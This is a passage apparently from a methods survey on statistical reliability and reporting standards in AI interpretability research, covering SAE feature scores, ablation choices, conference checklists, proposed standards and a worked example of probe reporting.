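The models and their SAEs are different, so independent random draws are very unlikely to produce this match. Something specific to each numbered draw probably shifted the scores of all features together. A possible cause is a random seed that fixed the order of the texts in the scoring prompt. The version of the ICC used for draws counts such a shift as variation within features, which lowers the ICC. Some of the instability attributed to the choice of examples may therefore come from a detail of the experiment's code. The shift would still affect the results of anyone who ran only one draw.

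Averages can also be stable when individual scores are not, because increases in some scores offset decreases in others. Detection on Apertus averaged between 0.599 and 0.604 in all five draws, so the result would look reproducible if a paper reported only the average. But the ICC was 0.07, and the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another no more than expected by chance (less than one shared feature, given 159 features). This matters for researchers who use the scores to choose features for steering or close study, but not for a paper that compares average scores.

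Detection scores are too coarse to rank features well. Each score came from ten activating and ten other texts, so classifying one text differently changes the score by 0.05, which is about the standard deviation between features. A low ICC can mean that the measurement is noisy, that the features barely differ, or both, and here it is probably both. More texts per feature would reduce the noise.

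### Splitting up the variance

An ICC handles one source at a time. A variance decomposition estimates several together. Van der Ben and colleagues modelled each score as an overall average plus separate contributions from the feature, the corpus, the draw, the explainer and the design of the SAE, and estimated how much each contribution varies. For simulation on Pythia, their table gives these shares:

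| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Draw | 50% |
| Corpus | 38% |
| Explainer | 5% |
| Paraphrase | 4% |
| Design of the SAE | 2% |

The paper's main text gives 59% for the draw. SAE design accounted for at most 3% of the variance in every score except detection on Apertus, where it accounted for 15% (interval 9% to 23%).

The five shares add up to nearly 100% and leave nothing for differences between features, so they only compare these sources with one another. They also depend on which alternatives the researchers included. The corpus's share might well have been smaller if they had used a third web collection instead of computer code. The 2% share for SAE design therefore applies only to these three designs and four corpora. Still, it shows that researchers can't credit a better score to their SAE if the earlier paper used a different corpus or draw.

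### The token at which researchers switch off a latent

A decomposition can also assign variance to the wrong source. By convention, researchers switch off a latent at its most active token, but that token can differ between SAEs. Noël measured how much this distorts comparisons. For each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-3-1B, he trained six SAEs from the same random starting weights, so latent 500, for example, begins as the same direction in all six. Each SAE differed in one training choice, such as the learning rate or the order of the texts.

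He then split the variance in the measured effects into differences between latents, differences between SAEs, and the interaction of the two. An interaction means that the latents rank differently in different SAEs. For example, switching off latent A might have a larger effect than switching off latent B in one SAE, but a smaller effect in another. Readers would naturally conclude that which latents matter depends on the SAE.

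| Model | Latents | Interaction, each SAE measured at its own tokens | Interaction, all SAEs measured at the same tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 93 | 7.6% of variance | 0.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 53 | 11.9% | 2.4% |

The method sets negative estimates to zero, so 0.0% means it detected no interaction. Most of the apparent disagreement disappeared once all six SAEs were tested at the same tokens.

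Noël also gives a generalizability coefficient, which predicts how well a ranking of latents from one set of SAEs would hold in another:

Eρ² = v_a / (v_a + v_ab + v_e/n)

Here v_a is the variance between latents, v_ab the interaction, v_e the remaining variance and n the number of SAEs. Sharing the tokens raised the coefficient from 0.738 to 0.869 for Gemma-2-2B and from 0.634 to 0.767 for Gemma-3-1B. He notes that this increase is not separate evidence, because a smaller v_ab raises the coefficient in the formula.

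Two of his SAEs had the same top token for only 13.9% of latents in Gemma-2-2B and 11.3% in Gemma-3-1B. For Gemma-2-2B, picking at random among the tokens where the latent was active would have given 3.5%. Agreement in Gemma-2-2B fell from 18.1% to 10.0% as the text collection grew from 96 to 1,536 sequences, because a larger collection contains more candidate tokens. Agreement was higher between SAEs that Google had released for Gemma-2-2B, but in one pair it was only 60.2% even for the most similar latents.

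Noël chose shared tokens where all six SAEs were strongly active. The SAEs may agree at such tokens anyway, which could have made the result look better than it should. He repeated the test with a rule that did not favour these tokens. The interaction stayed at 0.0% for Gemma-2-2B but was 6.3% for Gemma-3-1B, so token selection explains part of the improvement in the smaller model. Both rules also exclude latents that are never active at the same token in all six SAEs, which removed nearly half of the latents in one model and about two thirds in the other.

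This is a preprint by one author, on one family of models, with SAEs trained on far less text than released ones, so the size of the effect could be quite different for other models and SAEs. Still, the paper's history is a good argument for the check. In an earlier draft, Noël concluded that causal importance is not a property of a latent, but he withdrew that conclusion after separating the effect of the token from the effect of the SAE.

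### SAEs trained from different seeds

Noël gave his SAEs the same starting weights because he could not have matched their latents otherwise. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured the effect of changing only the random starting weights, by training pairs of SAEs on the same model and the same texts in the same order.

The latents of an SAE have no natural order, so the researchers used an algorithm that pairs each latent in one SAE with a different latent in the other and maximizes the average cosine similarity. They ran it separately on the encoder and decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

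By this definition, two SAEs with about 32,000 latents on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents, and two with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. The cutoff of 0.7 is a choice, but a slightly different one should not change the results much, because the similarities in the Pythia SAEs fell into a high group and a low group.

The share of latents found in only one SAE fell slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Overlap fell as the number of latents grew, and rose with longer training. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, an older way to keep few latents active, overlapped more than TopK SAEs, which allow a fixed number. Earlier studies of smaller L1 SAEs on GPT-2 had found that more than 90% of latents were shared, so the 30% figure does not apply to every SAE.

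As with Trott's attention heads, testing on more text can't replace training with a second seed. If a paper claims that a model has a feature for bridges, a second SAE with a matching latent is better evidence than a thousand more texts about bridges.

### Error or a real difference

Whether variation counts as error depends on what the researchers want to measure. If a feature's score changes because someone reworded its description without changing the meaning, or drew ten other texts from the same pool, the change is error. The right remedy is to average over several wordings and draws.

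Score differences between corpora may be real rather than sampling noise. In the study by van der Ben and colleagues, one Pythia feature had simulation scores between 0.74 and 0.81 on the Pile, C4 and computer code. On Wikipedia, the explainer described it as being about disclosures and directives, and the score was 0.44. The feature may be used differently in encyclopaedic text, or the examples may have been unlucky. Another feature responded to infections in ordinary text and to computer viruses in code. Its scores were fairly stable, at 0.69 to 0.88, even though the two descriptions differed.

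A single score per corpus can't separate real differences from noise. Several draws within each corpus can, because they show how much the score varies when the corpus stays the same:

real variance between corpora = observed variance between corpora − variance between draws

Suppose a feature's scores have a standard deviation of 0.15 across single draws from different corpora and 0.12 across draws from the same corpus. The real differences between corpora then have a standard deviation of √(0.15² − 0.12²), or 0.09. If the two figures were equal, there would be no evidence that the corpus matters. Van der Ben and colleagues make a rougher version of this argument. They found that scores were unreliable even between the Pile and C4, and specialised features are an unlikely explanation because both are general web text.

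When the differences between corpora are real, the paper should give a score for each corpus instead of an average with an error bar. The same applies to the replacement activations in a circuit search. Méloux and colleagues created some of their altered inputs by adding random noise, and found different circuits when they varied the amount of noise. They point out that changing the amount changes the question, because different components may respond to small and large disturbances.

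Differences between SAE seeds are harder to classify. Paulo and Belrose found that latents shared by more SAEs had better interpretability scores on average, which suggests that some of the unshared ones are noise. But other unshared latents scored well. The description of one, which responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, scored 0.865 out of 1. Such a latent may well describe something the model represents that the other SAE missed. The difference between seeds is then a serious objection to the claim that the SAE lists all the model's features, but not to the claim that the latent is meaningful.

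Variation between prompts can be both real and a source of error. There is no estimation noise in the edge scores that Méloux and colleagues calculated exactly, so the spread in those scores shows that an edge matters more for some prompts than for others. This variation causes sampling error only when researchers estimate the average from a limited set of prompts. Suppose an edge has a score of 2 on half of all prompts and 0 on the rest. With 10,000 prompts, a paper could correctly report an average of 1 with a standard error of 0.01, although the edge doesn't have a score near 1 on any prompt. Readers could tell from the standard deviation, which is also 1, that the scores vary widely, and from a histogram that they fall into two groups.

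## What conferences and journals require authors to report

Conferences and journals can ask authors to report more of these numbers than they otherwise would. Some large venues have authors fill in a checklist when they submit a paper. The checklists include error bars or sample sizes, but a paper can satisfy them without a null baseline.

### Error bars at NeurIPS

NeurIPS introduced its checklist in 2021. Recht (2025) describes how its question about statistics grew in *standard error of what now*, a blog post critical of the checklist. At first, the organisers asked only whether authors had reported error bars, for example across random seeds. In 2023, they began to accept other information about statistical significance, and in 2024 they added a long paragraph on what a good error bar looks like.

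That guidance is still in the 2026 version. Authors can answer "yes" if they give error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests for at least the experiments behind their main claims. They should state which source of variation the error bar covers, such as the data split or the random starting weights. They should also explain how they calculated it, what they assumed, and whether it is a standard deviation or a standard error.

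NeurIPS also warns against symmetric error bars that include impossible values. For example, the normal interval for 29 correct answers out of 30 runs from 90% to 103%. Authors who haven't checked that their errors are normally distributed should write "2-sigma" rather than claim a 96% confidence interval, because the percentage assumes a normal distribution.

This guidance removes most of the ambiguity of an unlabelled "±", but authors still don't have to report how many independent cases the error bar comes from. Authors with 1,000 prompts from 50 templates could calculate a standard error as though all 1,000 were independent, state that assumption, and answer "yes". A separate question on limitations does encourage authors to discuss whether their independence assumptions hold, and whether they tested only a few datasets or made only a few runs.

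Authors should also disclose whether the whole project used more compute than the experiments in the paper, for example because some experiments failed. This can alert readers to unreported attempts, but a figure in GPU-hours doesn't give the number of tests, which readers need to correct for multiple testing.

### The consequences of a "no"

NeurIPS desk-rejects papers that lack a checklist, meaning it rejects them without review. But authors can answer "no" to the question about error bars and explain, for example, that error bars would take too much compute. In its handbook for authors and reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers that a "no" is typically not grounds for rejection.

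This leniency is reasonable because a strict rule would shut out researchers who can afford only one training run. But NeurIPS also accepts "no" when it asks whether authors released their code, for instance if the code is proprietary. When authors give both answers, the paper doesn't report the spread between runs, and readers can't easily measure it themselves. Authors must still provide some way to reproduce the work, such as detailed instructions, but rebuilding an experiment from instructions takes far longer than running a script.

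Reviewers may also miss a careless "yes", because authors can put the supporting evidence in the supplementary material, which reviewers don't have to read, according to the NeurIPS handbook.

One rule in the handbook helps with null results by letting authors label a submission "Negative Results". Reviewers then get guidance on how to judge it as one. A study in which probes fail to beat random networks could use this label, although the organisers expect the bar to be high.

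### The ACL conferences

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) runs several language technology conferences that share a reviewing system, ACL Rolling Review. Authors who submit a paper complete its *Responsible NLP Research checklist*, which is largely based on the 2021 NeurIPS checklist.

Unlike NeurIPS, ACL Rolling Review asks directly for the number of examples, even for well-known benchmarks. It explains that a small difference in accuracy may be significant on a large test set but not on a small one.

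Authors also have to make clear whether a result comes from a single run, the average of several runs or the best one. The best run overstates a method's typical performance. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 points across seeds, the best of five runs will on average be about 3.5 points above the mean. ACL Rolling Review suggests the Clopper–Pearson interval, which suits small samples, as one way to make error bars. For 26 correct answers out of 30, the interval runs from 69% to 96%, slightly wider than the Wilson interval.

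A "no" is not grounds for rejection here either, provided the authors justify it. But papers that systematically fail to give either a section number or a reason face desk rejection. So do papers with misleading answers, according to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025). The announcement also introduced a rule that accepted papers appear with their completed checklists, as at NeurIPS. Readers can therefore check the answers against the paper, which may make authors more careful.

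### The Nature journals

The *Reporting Summary* (2023) from Nature Portfolio, the journal group that includes *Nature* and *Nature Machine Intelligence*, requires authors to confirm that they state the exact sample size for each group, with its unit of measurement. They must also confirm that they state whether measurements come from distinct samples or from repeated measurements of the same one. Readers could then tell whether 150 ratings cover 150 SAE features once each or 50 features three times each.

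Most interpretability papers probably do not have to meet this standard. All authors complete a checklist on editorial policy before peer review, but Nature Portfolio requires the reporting summary only "where relevant". In the version from Nature (2021), authors choose one of three fields: life sciences, behavioural and social sciences, or ecological, evolutionary and environmental sciences. A paper explaining a network that processes DNA sequences could go under life sciences, but a paper on a circuit in GPT-2 fits none of the three. The same is probably true of such a paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

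Authors in the life sciences have to disclose sample size, data exclusions, replication, randomisation and blinding, even if the answer is negative. Disclosing data exclusions would be useful in interpretability, where papers often show a few features without describing the rest.

Nature also has a separate form, the *Machine Learning Checklist*, for papers that use or develop machine-learning models. It begins with the availability of code and data, and authors must complete every field.

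### The rules side by side

The table lists the reporting items in each set of rules. For Nature Portfolio, it combines the general statistics items with the life sciences disclosures.

| | NeurIPS | ACL Rolling Review | Nature Portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample size | Not directly | Yes, number of examples | Yes, exact number per group |
| Unit of analysis | No | No | Yes, unit of measurement |
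| Source of variation | Yes | In part: single run, average or best | In part: distinct samples or repeated measurements |
| Null baseline | No | No | Not among the disclosures |
| Reliability estimate | No | No | Replication, for life sciences |
| Consequence of a "no" | Usually none; desk rejection for a missing checklist | None with a reason; desk rejection for systematically missing answers | The statistics boxes are "confirmed" and "n/a", with no box for "no" |

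A venue could ask for a null baseline, such as a network with random weights, just as rules for animal experiments ask about control groups, which serve the same purpose. EQUATOR Network's *The ARRIVE reporting checklist*, which covers research on live animals, requires authors to describe their control groups or explain why they had none.

ARRIVE also requires papers to state the exact number of experimental units and what the unit is, for example a single animal, a litter or a cage. The unit matters because animals from one litter resemble each other, much as prompts from one template do.

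### A truthful "yes" without a null baseline

The checklist answers that authors publish can be very short. In ACL Rolling Review's *Responsible NLP Checklist* (2026), as completed for one ACL 2026 paper, the question about error bars and summary statistics has a tick and the reply "Section 5, Section 6, Appendix A.3, D.2". A reader can't tell from this answer which source of variation the error bars cover or whether the paper includes a null baseline.

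Suppose another paper claims that BERT learned to represent sentiment, because a probe on one of its layers classifies 80% of 1,000 film-review sentences correctly. The paper reports a standard error of 1.3 points and a tiny p-value against guessing. These statistics are correct, so its authors can truthfully answer "yes" on either conference's checklist. But in the sentiment experiment in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, no layer of BERT beat networks with random weights. The hypothetical paper's claim would have the same weakness, and its checklist answers would not reveal it.

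The result of a correct significance test can also depend on the choice of score, which the checklist doesn't cover. Van der Ben and colleagues compared SAE designs on Pythia-160M using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. Between the Matryoshka and Standard designs, d was −0.44 on the simulation score and 0.01 on the fuzzing score. With about 250 features per design, the simulation difference is almost five standard errors. Authors who used only the simulation score could report a highly significant result and answer "yes" on the checklist, but they would have found no difference with fuzzing.

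Trott reports in a footnote to his study of attention heads that some of his conclusions depend on the measure he used. He measured each head's average attention to the previous token, and also tried dividing it by the attention of tokens to themselves. The two measures led to the same conclusions about when the heads develop, but to different conclusions about their position. An error bar across his nine seeds would not include this variation, because all nine use the same measure.

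Reviewers can still ask for a null baseline under the existing rules. The first question on the NeurIPS checklist is whether the claims in the abstract and introduction accurately reflect the paper's contributions and scope. A comparison with guessing is enough to test the claim that a probe can read sentiment from BERT. But if the claim in the abstract is that BERT learned to represent sentiment, a reviewer could object that it goes beyond the evidence unless the paper includes a comparison with an untrained network.

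### Whether checklists change what authors report

Recht argues that the statistics questions don't help. He calls them arbitrary rules and writes that nobody has explained why, or whether, they improve NeurIPS papers. He adds that the organisers described their first checklist as experimental but had no control group. He thinks a benchmark with 15 questions doesn't need error bars, because readers can look at the answers, and it is interesting if a model solves even one very hard problem.

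His last point is right about claims that something is possible. One success in ten attempts shows that a model can carry out an attack, and no interval is needed. But most interpretability claims are about what is typical, such as "most features of this SAE have a clear meaning". Examples don't settle such a claim, particularly when the authors chose them. The demand for evidence is fair, though, because a long checklist takes time that authors could spend on a control experiment.

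The existing evidence from AI conferences is indirect. *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023) examined authors' answers to an earlier checklist for language-technology conferences, including EMNLP 2020, which had 3,666 submissions. Its questions included whether authors reported the number of examples and summary statistics such as the mean, variance or error bars. Authors filled in the answers themselves, and there are no answers for papers submitted before the checklist began. The answers therefore show what authors claimed to report, but not whether the checklist changed what they reported.

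Only 16% of the papers in the benchmark audit by Bean and colleagues used statistics to compare models, even though the audit included NeurIPS papers up to 2024, well after the checklist began. This gives some reason to doubt the checklist's effect, but the audit pools papers from before and after 2021, so the share could have been rising.

A randomised trial would answer the question much better, and NeurIPS is well placed to run one because its program chairs already conduct randomised experiments on the review process. They could randomly assign submissions to the current checklist or to one with an added item requesting a null baseline, then have coders read the papers without knowing which checklist was used. If 16% of papers reported a null baseline under the current checklist and 26% under the new one, about 260 papers in each group would give 80% power. Coding them would take roughly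 as much reading as Bean and colleagues did.

### Statistics in physiology papers

Biomedical researchers have had reporting guidelines for longer, but many of their papers still omit basic information. For *Why we need to report more than Data were Analyzed by t-tests*, Weissgerber, Garcia-Valencia and colleagues reviewed all 328 original research articles that leading physiology journals published in June 2017. Two reviewers examined each article independently and settled disagreements by consensus.

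They looked at two common tests, the t-test, which compares two averages, and analysis of variance (ANOVA), which compares several. Both have versions for independent measurements and for repeated measurements of the same subjects, and using the wrong version gives the wrong p-value. Similarly, comparing two probes on the same prompts requires a different test from comparing them on separate prompts.

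| Information missing | Papers |
|---|---|
| Full details of which type of ANOVA the authors used | 213 of 225 (95%) |
| Which follow-up test they used after the ANOVA | 61 of 225 (27%) |
| Whether any t-test was for paired or independent measurements | 95 of 179 (53%) |

The 95% figure comes from a strict standard. A paper had to give the number and names of the factors (the variables that define the groups) and state for each one whether the measurements were independent. The other two figures each concern a single fact that an author could add in a few words.

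Of the 184 papers that used an ANOVA without mentioning repeated measures, 52 (28%) included at least one analysis that appeared to need a repeated-measures test. Weissgerber and colleagues could not tell whether these authors had used the wrong test or the right one without saying so. They also cite a study of experiments on prenatal treatments, in which 46% of papers had invalid analyses because the authors treated littermates as independent. Interpretability researchers make the same mistake when they treat examples built from the same template as independent.

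The review is some evidence that publishing a guideline isn't enough. It discusses guidelines including SAMPL, published in 2013, which asks authors to describe their statistics well enough for a reader with the data to verify the results. Weissgerber and colleagues write that few adopted it. The review doesn't show that mandatory rules fail, and because it covers a single month, it doesn't show whether reporting had improved.

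Weissgerber and colleagues recommend putting the details of each test in the legend of the figure or table that shows its result, because one paper often contains many small experiments. This is also true of interpretability papers, where a single "yes" on a checklist can't describe the error bars for a probe, an SAE and a steering vector. A checklist might be more useful if it asked for these details in each legend.

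### Preprints, company reports and forum posts

Much interpretability work appears outside these venues, as preprints, reports on company websites or forum posts. Their authors don't have to complete a checklist, and no reviewer has to approve the work before the public reads it. The well-known Anthropic studies in Noël's audit, for example, appeared on the company's site.

Anthropic included a random-network control in its 2023 SAE study, and AISI gave the number of attempts for its cyber evaluations. Both did so voluntarily, so readers can't assume that the next report will include the same information.

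Conference papers also often begin as preprints. NeurIPS allows this, so readers may see and cite a result months before any reviewer has checked it. For example, readers of the first public version of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* saw results from 20 null networks, while a later version used 100.

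## Proposed reporting standards and a worked report

The NeurIPS and ACL checklists have no item on null baselines. They apply to every kind of paper, so they also have no items on circuits, SAE features or steering vectors. Several groups of researchers have proposed standards to fill these gaps, mostly in 2026. Some standards set pass marks, while others only list what a paper should disclose.

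### A workflow for any interpretability claim

The broadest proposal is in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. It treats an explanation as a simplified model of the network, which researchers fit in order to answer certain questions. They have to choose the questions, the kinds of explanation they will consider, and a measure of error, D. An explanation e then has an average error of

L(e) = average over questions q of D(correct answer to q, answer given by e)

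For a truth probe, each question is whether a statement is true. The explanations considered are linear formulas, and D is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A probe with 87% accuracy therefore has an average error of 0.13.

The workflow has six steps:

1. State the behaviour and the inputs, along with the questions, the kinds of explanation and the measure of error.
2. Report the average error of the chosen explanation. A high error may mean that no explanation of this kind fits.
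3. Work out whether the evidence supports one explanation or several equally good ones. If there are several, report all of them.
4. Report uncertainty, for example across prompts, seeds and analysis settings.
5. Compare the result with null baselines.
6. State the scope of the claim (descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic), its assumptions, and the alternatives that remain open.

Checking whether several explanations fit equally well is the hardest step, and the conference checklists include nothing like it. For example, with the truth directions of Bürger and colleagues, t_G and t_G + t_P both separate true from false affirmative statements, so a researcher who tests only affirmative statements can't tell which one the network relies on. Testing negated statements as well can rule out t_G + t_P. Adding questions to a test can only narrow the set of explanations that fit perfectly.

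Authors don't have to use this notation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* presents it as a design tool, but requires authors to report the null baselines, the uncertainty and the scope.

An obvious objection is the amount of compute required. Null baselines for probes take little compute, and bootstrapping can reuse saved activations, as the paper points out. But researchers have to train a new SAE on each null network. Korznikov and colleagues reported a training time of 12 GPU-hours per SAE, so 100 null SAEs would take 1,200 GPU-hours. In that case, it is reasonable to train a few and report each score separately.

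The workflow also exempts exploratory work, which looks for hypotheses worth testing. That is sensible, but an exploratory result can look just like a tested one. While studying where researchers switch off latents, Noël withdrew five claims, and disproved two further explanations before they reached a draft. He writes that every explanation that survived on 96 text sequences failed on 384, although each had been statistically significant and had replicated across subsets of the data. Authors should therefore label exploratory results as such, and repeat them on new data before presenting them as findings.

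### Pass marks for circuits and feature scores

Méloux and colleagues suggest that authors call a circuit stable only if they repeat the search on at least 100 bootstrap samples of their prompts and the average Jaccard index between pairs of the resulting circuits exceeds 0.8. Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.8 share about 89% of their edges. Authors whose circuit falls short could still publish it with a caveat. Méloux and colleagues also want authors to report how much the circuit error varies, justify their search settings, and test other replacement activations.

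The bootstrap need not take much compute. If researchers save each edge's score on each prompt, they can average the saved scores over each bootstrap sample and reselect the edges without rerunning the model. They need to rerun it only to measure each new circuit's error.

The more serious objection is that the 0.8 threshold is arbitrary. Méloux and colleagues call it tentative, and their own bootstrap circuits averaged 0.561. The index also depends heavily on circuit size. Two six-edge circuits that differ in a single edge score 5/7, or 0.71, and fail, while two random circuits that each contain 90% of a model's edges score about 0.82 and pass. A paper should therefore report circuit size and the overlap expected by chance alongside the index.

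Van der Ben and colleagues propose a Stability Check for automated interpretability scores. Researchers score the same features several times, changing one part of the procedure each time, by default the random draw of example texts. The scores pass if their intraclass correlation is at least 0.5 and the lists of top features overlap at least twice as much as expected by chance.

The cutoff of 0.5 comes from a guideline in the *Journal of Chiropractic Medicine*, under which anything lower counts as poor reliability. None of the four scores that van der Ben and colleagues tested reached it when the example texts changed. By the same formula that predicts reliability from two halves of the data, averaging five draws would raise the detection score's correlation on Pythia from 0.18 for single draws to about 0.52. Averaging would not help the simulation score, whose correlation was slightly below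 zero.

The overlap requirement, by contrast, is too easy to meet. With 250 features, two random top-ten lists have an average Jaccard index of about 0.02. Two lists that share just one feature pass, with an index of 1/19, or about 0.05. Authors can also choose which part of the procedure to vary. If they change only the wording of the descriptions, three of the four scores pass the correlation test on both models, so readers should look for the default version of the check.

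The same paper has a Minimum Reporting Checklist with five entries:

- the name, size and domain of the text collection
- the number of example texts and how the authors selected them
- the number of independent draws
- the name and version of the model that wrote the descriptions
- at least one measure of stability

It leaves out the model that scores the descriptions and the layer the SAE reads, although van der Ben and colleagues acknowledge that both can affect the scores. Authors should report both, along with the number of features.

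Pass marks like these are useful for deciding when a result needs a caveat. But there is no evidence that a circuit with an index of 0.81 is better than one with 0.79, so the exact value matters more than whether the circuit passed.

### Ablation figures

Ablation means switching off part of a network to see what changes. Noël asks authors who ablate SAE latents to do four things:

1. Report the token at which they measured the effect, and how many tokens they used per latent.
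2. Divide the effect by the size of the change they made to the activation.
3. Leave out special tokens, such as the marker at the start of a text, and check the SAE's explained variance.
4. Report the range of results across reasonable ways of training the SAE.

Dividing a latent's effect by the size of the change made to the activation can reverse a conclusion. Switching off a rarely active latent typically changes the activation by about 3.6 units, compared with 14.8 for the most frequently active ones. Noël compared the rarest latents of a trained SAE with equally rare latents of a random one. The trained latents' raw effects were 0.68 times as large as the random latents' (95% interval 0.46 to 0.96), but their effects per unit of change were 1.69 times as large (1.17 to 2.50). Both intervals exclude 1, so an author could publish either result as statistically significant.

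The raw effect measures how much the output changes when the latent is switched off, and the adjusted effect measures how sensitive the output is to a change of a given size along the latent's direction. Authors should report both, especially when they lead to different conclusions.

Following the advice on special tokens prevents an even larger error. Including the first position in the text lowered the explained variance of one of Google's released SAEs from 0.863 to −3.5, which would make a good SAE look useless.

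### Disclosure of causal assumptions

Lin and Liu want authors to say in the abstract whether they are claiming a causal relationship or only an association. Authors who make a causal claim would also name the method that supports it and list its assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each. For every core assumption, they would provide a test, a sensitivity analysis, or a statement of what finding would count against it. They would also discuss how the conclusions change if an assumption fails.

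Lin and Liu list three assumptions about the circuit that supplies the name "Mary": the circuit includes every route by which the model finds the name, replacing activations doesn't switch on a parallel route, and the chosen score captures the behaviour. They recommend testing the first two.

Lin and Liu discuss three objections. One is that interpretability is engineering, not causal science. They reply that authors can avoid the requirement by describing their results without causal language. This works only if the whole paper avoids such language, including words like "mechanism" and "responsible for". Another objection is that formal disclosure is premature. They reply that they don't prescribe a causal framework and only ask authors to disclose assumptions that their experiments already need.

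Their third objection is that authors may fill the new section with boilerplate. Lin and Liu answer that reviewers need guidance on telling real assumptions and tests from routine text. But in their audit, two coders given the same rubric often disagreed about whether a paper had disclosed its assumptions, so reviewers would probably disagree too. Requiring a specific test would be easier to enforce than requiring a good discussion.

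### Community review and false assurance

A fixed standard may become outdated quickly in a young field. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) proposes an online platform where researchers would keep reviewing work after publication and could post failed replications, partial results and criticisms too small for a paper. Guidelines would come from these discussions, and each would have a page where people argue for or against it with evidence.

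The motivating example is a pair of peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a network. A third study found that both were partly right but not comparable, because their methods differed. Peer reviewers had assessed each paper separately, as is usual, and hadn't caught this.

The paper's sample guidelines include running a method on null baselines to check that its score drops, and testing on random or complete sets of cases instead of hand-picked ones. Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, so they want guidelines to be only one part of an evaluation. Van der Ben and colleagues describe their check as a minimum condition, not a guarantee of validity.

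The risk of false assurance depends partly on how an item is worded. Authors can answer "yes" to "Did you use a null baseline?" after testing one random network with an untuned probe. False assurance is less likely if they must report the number of null runs, the mean and spread of the scores, and which weights they redrew. These details also give readers something to check.

### The proposals side by side

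| Proposal | Covers | Null baseline | Variation or reliability | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* | Any claim that researchers test | Required | Confidence sets, bootstrap or sensitivity analysis | None |
| Méloux and colleagues | Circuits | Not in the recommendations | Bootstrap overlap and circuit error | Jaccard index above 0.8 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Automated interpretability scores | Only chance overlap | Intraclass correlation or overlap of top features | 0.5 and twice chance |
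| Noël | Ablation of SAE latents | Not a separate item | Range across ways of training the SAE | None |
| Lin and Liu | Causal claims | Not specifically | Sensitivity analysis is one option | None |
| Lan and colleagues | Interpretability in general | Sample guideline | Left to the community | None |

These standards mostly complement one another. A paper that finds a circuit and claims that it causes a behaviour could follow four of them. But none of the main lists includes the unit of analysis or the number of independent cases, a gap they share with the NeurIPS checklist.

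### General standards for machine learning

Some broader standards cover part of this gap. Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues published REFORMS in 2024 as a checklist of 32 questions for scientists in any field who use machine learning. It includes questions on sample size, uncertainty and suitable baselines, but they designed it for studies that use models to make predictions about the world, not for studies of the models' internals.

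Bean and colleagues give eight recommendations for people who build benchmarks, each with its own checklist. Several would also improve a probing study. The first is to define what the benchmark measures and what it leaves out. For a truth probe, authors would have to say whether "truth" includes opinions, predictions and negated sentences. Other items are to control for unrelated abilities, sample test items that represent the whole task, and include variations that language models are known to be sensitive to.

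*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a website that gathers published benchmark results and shows what information is missing. The site's 28 fields come from a review of 52 papers and interviews with people who use evaluations. It shows whether a result includes the settings needed to repeat it, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether different reports of the same score agree. By design, it assigns no grades or pass marks.

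The site covers 5,816 models and about 100,000 results. At least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of combinations of model, benchmark and score, and the typical benchmark had 10.7% of the requested documentation. The agreement check flags scores that differ by more than 5% without accounting for sampling error, a weakness the paper acknowledges. On a benchmark with 30 questions, two changed answers trigger the flag.

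### Adoption so far

None of the six interpretability proposals names a conference, journal or outside research group that has adopted it. Most are only months old. Lin and Liu recommend theirs to NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, and Lan and colleagues write that their platform has no user engagement yet.

*Evaluation Cards* is further along because it already runs as a public site, and its creators are working on integrating it with Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. But they collected many of the results automatically from existing sources, so the size of the collection doesn't show that developers have changed what they report. The field for a link to a preregistration, a plan published before the experiment, was empty for every benchmark.

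### Usefulness on real tasks

Some researchers think interpretability should be judged by whether it helps with practical tasks, and that statistical standards are a distraction. This is partly right, because if a probe reliably catches lies in a deployed system, its users may not care whether it detects a "truth direction" or something correlated with one.

A claim that a probe is useful, for example that it catches lies, also needs a number of independent cases, an error bar and a baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that benchmarks of usefulness can also give false positives without these safeguards. For a practical claim, the best baseline is often the simplest alternative, such as asking another language model to read the reply. A probe that beats random networks but not this alternative may be scientifically interesting without being useful.

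A wrong explanation can also make a practical fix fail. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a translation model trained on texts in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes the model choose the masculine form could respond to doctors or to men. If it responds to doctors, the model is biased and changing the neuron might help, but if it responds to men, the change could damage correct translations. Researchers can't distinguish the two cases using the training texts, so they have to test sentences about female doctors and men in other jobs.

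### A full report of the 87% probe

The claim "a probe at layer 12 detects false statements with 87% accuracy" omits almost everything a reader needs to evaluate it. The table shows what a complete report could contain. The claim and all the figures are invented.

| Item | What the paper reports |
|---|---|
| Models | One language model with 32 layers, from one training run |
| Probe | Linear, fitted to 1,000 statements from 100 templates |
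| Choice of layer | Layer 12 did best on 200 validation statements from 20 other templates |
| Test set | 400 statements from 40 further templates, ten each; half are true and none are negated |
| Accuracy | 348 of 400, or 87%; guessing gives 50% |
| Effective sample size | About 143, with an intraclass correlation of 0.2 within templates |
| 95% interval | 81.5% to 92.5%, for the choice of test statements |
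| Variation from the training statements | Standard deviation of 1.5 points over 100 resamples of whole templates |
| Null baseline | 100 networks with all weights redrawn, each at its best validation layer: mean 78%, standard deviation 2.5 points, highest 84% |
| p-value | 0.0099 |
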